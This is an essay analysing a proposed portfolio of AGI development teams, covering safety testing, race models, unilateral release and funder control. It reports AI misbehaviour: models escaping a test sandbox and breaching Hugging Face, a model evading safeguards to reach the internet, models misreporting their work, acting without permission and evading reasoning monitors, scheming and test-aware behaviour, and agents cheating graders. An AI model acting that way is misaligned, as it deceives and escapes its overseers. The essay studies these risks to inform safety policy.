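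| Safety test at each review | Careful teams pass | Careless teams pass | Careful share after three reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 23% |
| Good test | 90% | 50% | 63% |
| Good test, with up to three attempts | 99.9% | 87.5% | 31% |
| Weak test | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Careless teams learn to pass without becoming safer | 90% | 90% | 23% |
| Parent counts the faults that teams report | 70% | 90% | 12% |

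Giving teams three attempts at a good safety test removes most of its value, assuming the results vary by chance between attempts. Judging teams by how few faults they report is worse than having no test, because teams that look harder for faults have more to report.

Even the good test does not add careful teams. Of 100 initial teams, 14 survive three reviews without the test, and about three of those are careful. With the test, fewer than four survive, and about two are careful. The parent would need to start with more teams or give those that fail time to improve. These figures assume that teams never change, but a careless team that expects to lose its funding has a reason to become careful.

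The parent could instead remove the disadvantage careful teams face, for example by paying for safety staff separately and giving those teams longer between reviews. If that raised their chance of surviving from 0.4 to 0.6, half the surviving teams would be careful, even without a safety test.

A safety requirement only works if somebody can measure safety. A would-be investor suggested on a forum that the Singularity Institute act as a safety rating agency for a fund with a large pool of AGI designs. The institute would have had to tell safe designs from unsafe ones before anyone had built an AGI.

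Recent tests show that some measurement is possible. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards on OpenAI's released products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none. The difference is large enough that a parent could reasonably use such a test at a review. But a clean result cannot show that the true rate is zero, and the evaluation covers a kind of failure that OpenAI already knew about.

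Scores can also change. On 22 September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of the model's alignment evaluations and corrected its results on a health test because of a misconfiguration. A parent that had used the original scores to choose between two closely matched teams might have chosen the wrong one.

Capabilities are usually easier to measure than safety, because a system has to complete a task to get a good score. A parent can therefore require specific safeguards from any team whose system reaches a certain capability level. OpenAI applied a similar rule to itself in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, so it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Such a rule can fail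 if a system deliberately does badly on the capability test, or if the safeguards don't work.

### The case for making the leading design safe later

Legg's second rule saves effort. If ten teams each do safety work specific to their own designs and the parent keeps only one, nine-tenths of that work is wasted, apart from any lessons that carry over. Teams also cannot secure the details of a design that does not exist yet, and early theory may turn out to be about the wrong kind of system.

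Real systems also show which failures occur. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI trained Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably and added monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity. Before the break-in, its engineers could have imagined many failures, but they would have known less about which to work on first.

### The case against

The leading design may be hard to repair. If the same training that makes a system capable also gives it a harmful tendency, removing the tendency may make the system less capable, or the repair may only hide the tendency. In the conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded, Yudkowsky had little hope that such late repairs would work. Legg's first rule could make the problem worse, because a team that has survived several reviews by taking shortcuts may not understand its system well enough to repair it.

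There may also be too little time to add safety later. Suppose 30% of leading designs can't be made safe, and each month of work on one of the others has a 10% chance of making it safe. Two months of work then give a 13% chance of a safe system, and a year gives 50%. In the earlier comparison of funding plans, the portfolio needed at least a 46% chance to do better than the centralised plan, which would take eleven months of work under these assumptions. The lead among AI models often changes hands within weeks, so a team that took that long would probably be overtaken.

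By then the team also has the most to lose by stopping. It would have given up little in its first year, but stopping when it is winning may wipe out most of its value, and with it much of the value of the parent's stake. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic disagreeing publicly about whether to slow down while both were preparing to go public.

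Some models cannot be repaired after release. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model about a week before its planned launch because its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, as saying that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw it. If there is a first-mover effect, releasing the first AGI is equally irreversible.

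One forum commenter compared Legg's reasoning to the case for gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that people can prepare for a similar virus in nature. Critics reply that the altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. A team that builds an AGI to find out how to make it safe takes a similar risk, and the danger begins before release. For example, the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face had first broken out of an isolated test environment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

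The comparison is imperfect because outside developers will keep trying to build AGI whatever the funder does, whereas if virologists decide not to make a particular virus, perhaps nobody ever will. It also fits only when a system is capable enough that a single escape could do permanent harm. Learning from the failures of a weaker system is more like studying a mild virus that is already in circulation.

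### Anti-scheming training

Researchers have tried adding safety to existing models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). Scheming means secretly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. The researchers could not observe scheming directly, so they counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

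"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" tested versions of two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that were trained to reason about written anti-scheming principles before acting. In 26 evaluations unlike the training examples, covering more than 180 situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

This is about a thirtyfold reduction, and it came from additional training on models that were already capable. But a rate of 0.4% would still mean 400 covert actions in 100,000 similar situations, and even one covert action by a powerful enough system could be too many.

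The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because part of it may come from the models behaving better when they think they are being tested. Their written reasoning often mentioned this possibility, and the researchers found that covert actions became rarer when the models were more aware of being tested and more common when they were less aware. The researchers could check this only because they could read the reasoning, which may not be possible with later systems. They also did not study the case that worries Yudkowsky most, a model that already has a hidden aim and behaves well in training to protect it.

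### Automated safety researchers

Late repair would be more practical if AI could do most of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this for ten failures, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent the result to a separate evaluator.

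The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean. With two tests, closing 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other gives 40%, while closing none of it on one gives zero regardless of the other. A parent could use the same rule at its reviews, so that teams couldn't make up for failing one safety test by doing very well on another.

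For all ten failures, the top method improved behaviour on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

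In comparisons on sycophancy, the full system of agents beat the human ideas but closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

Another experiment in the paper is closer to Legg's situation, because a weaker AI had to repair a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The early version had already received some training with alignment in mind, so the experiment didn't test whether an AI could repair a system whose builders had ignored safety. The two models were also only two index points apart, so the result doesn't show whether an AI could repair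 a successor far more capable than itself.

Chen and colleagues also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which is the problem with repeated attempts listed in the table of milestones. The researchers excluded the cheating they detected, but they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A human team whose funding depends on a test might try harder to hide its cheating.

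The method works only on failures that somebody has already turned into tests, and the agents' gains did not carry over well when they had only one test to improve on. The researchers did not check whether the gains survive the extensive further training that a leading team would presumably want to do. Each agent could make about 30 attempts in two days because each attempt was short, but it could make only one in that time if the failure appeared only after a system had worked for two days.

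### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest test of whether a leading developer will stop came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

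Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A parent that judged teams by how many tasks their systems completed could easily have counted this as progress.

The decision is good evidence that late tests can find a serious problem and that a company with a lot to lose will sometimes act on the result. OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched new products. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only an improvement, whereas a team with the first AGI might have nothing else to sell.

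The episode is weaker evidence that developers can repair the faults they find. OpenAI turned to future models and 50 days later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional projects. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This resembles one of the two faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1, although OpenAI may have made it much less severe.

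GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that OpenAI is losing ground, because similar scores on increasingly misleading tests mean worse behaviour. That may be right, but unchanged behaviour would produce the same scores, and the two explanations become harder to tell apart as models get better at recognising tests.

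OpenAI quickly repaired one fault that outside testers found in GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, an updated version refused every such request. The whole assessment took less than three weeks. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so OpenAI had repaired a second layer of protection against a well-understood kind of misuse, and repairing a system's aims could be much harder.

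OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes that began with its initial training data, so these models were also not made capable first and safe afterwards. OpenAI's record therefore supports continuous safety work with a final check more than it supports leaving most of the work until the end.

A willingness to hold back an unsafe system adds a lot to Legg's plan. The next table uses the same chances of being first as the earlier comparison, 20% for the portfolio and 5% for the centralised plan. It assumes that an outside developer goes first whenever the funder holds back an unsafe system.

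| Chance of a safe outcome | Release whatever happens | Hold back if unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, a year for repairs (50% safe) | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Portfolio, two months for repairs (13% safe) | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Centralised plan (95% safe) | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With only two months for repairs, a portfolio that releases its system even if it is unsafe does more harm than a funder who does nothing (0.30). If the portfolio holds back unsafe systems, it does slightly better than doing nothing. Holding back unsafe systems barely changes the centralised plan's result, because its system is rarely unsafe.

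These gains depend on tests that identify unsafe systems. If the tests catch only half of them, the 0.37 falls to 0.355. The parent must also be able to stop the team, and the shelved system must do no harm inside the laboratory. Mint notes that many of the known incidents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never planned to release. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The parent therefore needs safety conditions for testing and internal use as well as for releases.

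## Competition between teams and the risk of a dangerous release

Progress reviews can leave a parent with mostly careless teams even if no team changes its habits. Competition can also make a careful team careless, because a team that expects to lose may drop precautions to go faster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

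### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AGI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. (Armstrong and colleagues write µ for m.) Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

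Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, for a score of 0.1. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.2. The risk of disaster is then 70%. It would have been 20% if the more capable team had won.

The limit m measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. If m is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. If m is 10, dropping every precaution helps only a tenth as much as that move.

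A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind which team succeeds safely, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount d:

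- Its chance of winning rises by d/m. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because the system is safe with probability s either way and a safe win is worth e more than a safe defeat. The gain is dse/m.
- If the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, it has raised the risk of disaster by d. The loss is d/n.

The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = m/(en). The risk of disaster is then

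1 − m/(en)

provided that m is less than en. Otherwise the teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero. With m = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Extra teams make things worse because each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to care how dangerous its own system would be if it did.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends only on the two most capable teams. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can still win by setting its own safety just below s minus the gap in capability between them. Its expected payoff would then be about s − gap, compared with s(1 − e) if it accepts defeat, where e is enmity. It accepts defeat only if s is no higher than gap/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a gap of 0.1, the leader chooses 0.1 if enmity is 1 and 0.5 if enmity is 0.2. The best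 of five teams is ahead by only m/6 on average, so with m = 1 and e = 1 the average risk is 83%.

In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and less capable teams choose less safety. The table gives the risk of disaster in all three cases when m is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
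| Two | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| Five | 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

### A portfolio in the race model

The parent company in Legg's proposal would own part of every team. If people in each team also hold shares in the parent, they lose less when a sister team wins, so their enmity should fall. If it fell from 1 to 0.2, the risk of a dangerous release among five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability would fall from 80% to zero.

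But the parent also reviews the teams' progress, and the teams will probably learn something from the results. The risk for five friendly teams is 39% if every team learns all the results, and 54% if each team learns only its own. A team that knows it is fairly capable still worries about losing to a less capable team that takes more risks, so it cuts corners too. Even with enmity close to zero, five such teams would run a risk of about 17%.

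The parent should not necessarily publish its reviews, however. If m is 3 and enmity is 0.2, the risk for five teams is 15% when everyone knows everything, but only 1.3% when each team knows just its own capability. In the second case, adding teams reduces the risk, which is 5.3% for two teams. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that the best of them is weak. Whether a parent should share results or add teams therefore depends on m, which nobody knows.

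A shared parent also does not reduce enmity towards outside developers. Suppose five funded teams compete with 19 outside teams, as in the earlier example. Each funded team has four friendly rivals and 19 hostile ones, so its average enmity is still 0.86. However, adding teams to an already crowded race raises the risk only slightly. With m = 1, full enmity and no information, going from 20 teams to 24 raises it from 95% to 96%. The number of teams matters most when a portfolio would turn one or two serious projects into six or seven.

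These percentages come from a very simple model. Its teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas a real team under pressure may persuade itself that a shortcut is harmless. The modelled teams also choose their level of safety only once and never respond to each other. The results that seem most likely to hold in a better model are that the risk is lower when there is less enmity between teams and when cutting corners gains a team little.

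### How many teams enter

Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given, but teams decide whether to enter. A race to AGI resembles an all-pay contest, in which every team pays its own costs whether or not it wins. Suppose the prize is $100 billion and competing costs $15 billion. Six equally matched teams would each expect to win about $17 billion, so they enter. A seventh would reduce each team's expected winnings to about $14 billion, so it stays out. If competing costs $30 billion, only three teams enter.

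AGI is expensive to develop, which gives some reason to expect few teams to compete. A prize for second place could draw in more. In the example, a second prize of $25 billion would bring in two more teams, and AI companies slightly behind the leader do earn a lot of money. A funder like Legg's parent could also enlarge the field by paying the costs of teams that might otherwise have stayed out. A portfolio of teams that would have competed anyway adds less danger of this kind, but also fewer new designs.

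### Models in which firms can respond

In more recent models, competitors can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

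The firms can race at full speed or slow down to keep pace with safety. Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 20% a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms keep pace with safety, profits grow by 10% a year and there is no risk. Under these invented numbers, both firms are better off racing as long as the risk of disaster is below 10% a year. A 10% annual risk means an even chance of disaster within about seven years, so firms that care only about profit would accept a lot of danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to others would be more willing to hold back.

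When the risk is higher, firms can restrain themselves without outside enforcement. Over an intermediate range of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. When the risk is higher still, only pacing is stable. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they cannot monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to stop first.

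Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a firm's new capabilities only when it deploys them, the firm can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. The 2013 result that information is dangerous comes from a different situation, in which Armstrong's teams can use information only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to check that a rival is holding back. A parent that can order its teams to slow down is in a better position than either group, because it can collect all the information without passing it on.

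Most of these newer models have only two players, so they cannot show what a fifth team would change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this as a limitation, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a moratorium between countries, also has two players. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a more relevant result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The earlier calculations left out this drawback of dividing a funder's fixed budget among teams. The parent could avoid some of it by setting each team's safety budget itself.

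### The urn argument

Extra teams can be dangerous even without rivalry between them, because each AGI built is another chance of an unsafe one. If each system has an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of five is unsafe is 41%. Funding more teams also raises the chance that at least one of them builds a safe system.

The argument assumes that one unsafe system can cause a catastrophe even when safe ones exist. People who believe this usually think attack is easier than defence, because humans are fragile and easy to threaten, and an AI trying to harm them would need only one plan to work. If they are right, having a safe AGI three months before someone else builds an unsafe one helps very little. It is then better to build AGI systems rarely, inspect each one carefully, and use the safe ones to make the next more likely to be safe.

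Others reply that one good project could protect the others by finding an alignment method that every developer can use, or by producing clear evidence that the usual training methods are dangerous. On this view, it is better to have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a 40% chance of solving it. This seems more plausible while systems are still too weak for any one of them to cause a catastrophe. It also depends on companies sharing valuable discoveries with their competitors, which they may not want to do.

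The urn argument is weakest if there is a first-mover effect, because only one draw then matters and extra teams do harm only by making the race more intense. The danger is also smaller than the argument implies if developers copy each other's mistakes. And a portfolio makes fewer draws than it has teams if the parent drops most teams before they build anything dangerous.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it was always wrong to think of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their systems. This is a good reason to spend money on reducing the risk, but the number of teams still matters, because five careful teams have more chances to fail than one equally careful team.

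### The unilateralist's curse

A team may also launch a dangerous system because it believes the system is safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any one of whom can take some step alone. A harmful step will be taken if even one of them wrongly thinks it is good. The most optimistic person in effect decides for the whole group, and in a larger group that person's judgement is likely to be further from the truth.

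The hydrogen bomb is one example of a secret that a single group made public. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny.

If each of N people has an independent probability p of misjudging a harmful step as good, the chance that at least one does so is

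1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five teams each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a launch safe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 23%. With ten teams it is 40%. The result would be a unilateral release, in which one team launches a system that the others judge too dangerous.

The group can reduce this risk by changing who decides whether to release a system. In the next table, each of five teams has a 5% chance of misjudging a system, whether it is dangerous or safe, and their mistakes are independent.

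| Rule | Chance of launching a dangerous system | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any team can launch alone | 23% | Almost none |
| One chosen team decides | 5% | 5% |
| The majority decides | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Every team must agree | Almost none | 23% |

Bostrom and colleagues point out that letting any one person decide removes the curse, even if that person is chosen arbitrarily, such as by height, but the group then depends on that person's judgment. In the table, a majority vote does much better because three of the five teams must make the same mistake for the vote to go wrong. It would do no better than a single decider if all five teams relied on the same misleading test.

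In principle, teams could also correct for the curse without voting. Each team would require stronger evidence before acting, and would raise that requirement as more teams became able to take the same step. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the best threshold for action nearly doubles when the group grows from two people to four. But this remedy assumes that all the teams want the same thing, and a team that wants to win has a reason to lower its threshold when it has more rivals.

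Legg's parent organisation could require its own approval for every launch. A funded team could then launch a dangerous system only if the parent mistakenly approved it. If the parent's mistakes were independent of the teams' mistakes, the 23% risk would fall to about 1%. But the parent would probably rely on evidence from the team that wants to launch. If that evidence misled it half the time, the risk would be about 11%. The parent might also block a safe system and let a less careful outsider finish first.

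The parent's veto applies only to the teams it funds. Suppose five funded teams and four outside developers can all build the same system, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly launching it. If the funded teams are unsupervised, the chance of at least one wrongful launch is 37%. A parent that never made a mistake would still leave a 19% chance, all of it from the outside developers.

### When competition rewards safety

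Competition can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic set out to create a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially and by getting AI companies to compete on safety.

In the original race model, a team loses one unit of score for each unit of safety. Suppose that customers and good recruits prefer safe companies, and that their support makes up for half of that loss. With no information, m = 1 and full enmity, the risk for five teams then falls from 80% to 60%. If their support makes up for 80% of the loss, the risk falls to zero.

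The company that starts such a race must also compete in it, and in the same example a sixth team raises the risk from 80% to 83%. To offset that increase, the company's influence would have to recover about a sixth of the score that every team loses through safety. It is hard to say whether Anthropic has had that much influence, because nobody can observe how its rivals would have behaved without it.

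Customers reward safety when they can see it and would suffer from its absence. A business has good reason to avoid an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, which may help explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a pathogen, since it bears only a tiny share of that risk. Competition is therefore likely to make AI reliable for its users before it makes AI safe for everyone else.

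Amodei no longer thinks that a race to the top is enough. In the essay, published in September 2026, he says that AI companies must also slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

### Promises to step aside or pause

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

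Removing a close competitor could greatly reduce the risk of disaster in the race model. Suppose all teams know each other's capability, enmity is 1, and the leader's capability is 0.1 ahead of the second team's and 0.4 ahead of the third's. The leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.1 without risking its lead. If the second team drops out, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, and the risk of disaster falls from 90% to 60%.

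The promise is difficult to apply, though. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to success, at a time when winning seemed most valuable. If two companies had both made the promise and were nearly level, it would be unclear which of them should stop.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published a new statement of the company's principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared it with the charter for Euronews and found no mention of stepping aside. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is weaker than the charter's promise because it has no specific trigger and doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing. But the charter was still on OpenAI's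 website in August 2026, so the company has not clearly withdrawn that promise.

Anthropic also weakened a promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. It had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

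This closely resembles how the leader behaves in the race model, where it can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. A serious argument for the new rule is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But leads at the frontier are usually short, so a company that pauses only when it is well ahead may rarely have to pause.

### The pauses of 2026 and the calls for pacing

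Companies did slow down later that year. By August 2026, OpenAI had paused some of its training, and Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Drivers lose little by obeying the flag because their rivals may not overtake them, but an AI company that paused had no such protection.

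By July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Their description deserves some weight because they work at the companies under that pressure. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down but did not specify when anyone should use it.

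The companies paused for different reasons. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January, and said no security incident had prompted the decision. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

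UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) puts Anthropic's delay at six weeks or more. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller experiments continued, which would offset part of the delay. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

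A six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice in a field where the median leading model stays ahead for about seven weeks. It is good evidence that a company will sometimes slow down without being forced to, and it is more than people would have expected from the February policy. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares had been listed 11 days earlier and rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to a longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. But the company also joined a major share index that day and received a favourable rating from a broker, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

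Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research into making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days with much more capable models, so Anthropic's own period is at most about a quarter as long. A company that wanted to go slower but feared doing so alone would act this way. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

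In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the two firms pace themselves, the leader holds back while the firm behind races to catch up. By this model, rivals' continued training during Anthropic's delay would not prove that restraint had failed. A better test would come when they drew level, because both firms must then hold back. A pause also reduces the danger slowly in this model. If the leader's capability is a year of full-speed work ahead of safety, and safety advances at half that speed, the pause must last two years before the risk disappears.

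Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes a similar complaint about the length of the slowdown. He welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction, but thinks that very low risk would require many years of slowdown and therefore probably agreement with China. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

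Some critics suspect the leading companies want rules to protect them from smaller competitors. A slowdown could also save them money, since each new model costs more than the last. These motives are a reason to examine the details of any law, but they don't show the danger is imaginary. Amodei argues that self-regulation cannot work because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. This is the same problem as the unilateralist's curse, and it would exist even if every company had good motives.

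Competition law creates another obstacle. UA.News notes that an agreement between rivals to slow down might count as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A portfolio has an advantage if the parent owns its teams outright, because a company can normally tell its own divisions to slow down. If the parent holds only minority stakes, as a venture capital firm usually does, the teams are separate companies and the parent may face the same legal question as OpenAI.

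## Whether a safety-focused parent can keep control

Legg's parent organisation first has to drop weak teams, which it can do simply by ending their funding. Later it has to make the winning team put safety first, but by then that team may no longer need the parent's money.

### The parent's powers and how they weaken

The parent needs to be able to see each team's work, withhold the next payment, stop a release, and move people and results between teams. Each of these powers comes from a different legal instrument.

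| Power | Usual instrument | How it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| See the work | A board or observer seat, or a contract right to inspect | Managers choose what the board hears |
| Withhold the next payment | Funding in stages, each with a milestone | Other investors offer the money |
| Stop a release | Most of the votes or directors, or a veto in a contract | New shares dilute the votes, the parties renegotiate the contract, or staff refuse to go along |
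| Move people and results | Outright ownership, or licences to share code | Employees resign, or other shareholders object |

A parent's stake is diluted when the company sells new shares to other investors. Suppose a parent buys 20% of a new company, which then raises money four times. Each time, the new shares make up a fifth of the enlarged company, so every existing stake shrinks by a fifth. If the parent buys none of the new shares, its stake falls to 16%, 12.8%, 10.2% and finally 8.2%. To stay at 20%, it would have to buy a fifth of every new issue. If the four rounds raised $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, that would cost about $2.2 billion, including $2 billion in the last round.

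Real rounds can be much larger. OpenAI had completed a $122 billion round by April 2026, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*, and a fifth of that is about $24 billion.

Venture capital investors usually negotiate vetoes as well, for example over a sale of the company. These rights normally come with a special class of shares that converts into ordinary shares when the company lists on a stock exchange. The parent would therefore lose its veto at the listing, when the company would gain access to the most money.

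Withholding a payment gives the parent control only while the team can't raise the money elsewhere. If another investor can replace the payment within a month, the parent delays the team by a month at most and ends up owning a smaller share of the company.

Even a legally sound veto over releases works only if the parent learns of the danger in time, decides to act, and gets the staff to obey. If each of these steps has an 80% chance of success, the veto works about half the time. In the earlier comparison, holding back every unsafe system raised the portfolio's chance of a safe outcome by three percentage points. With this veto, and tests that catch only half the unsafe systems, the gain is less than one percentage point.

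### DeepMind under Google

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried some of these instruments. None had the kind of parent Legg described, because the safeguards in each case covered a single team.

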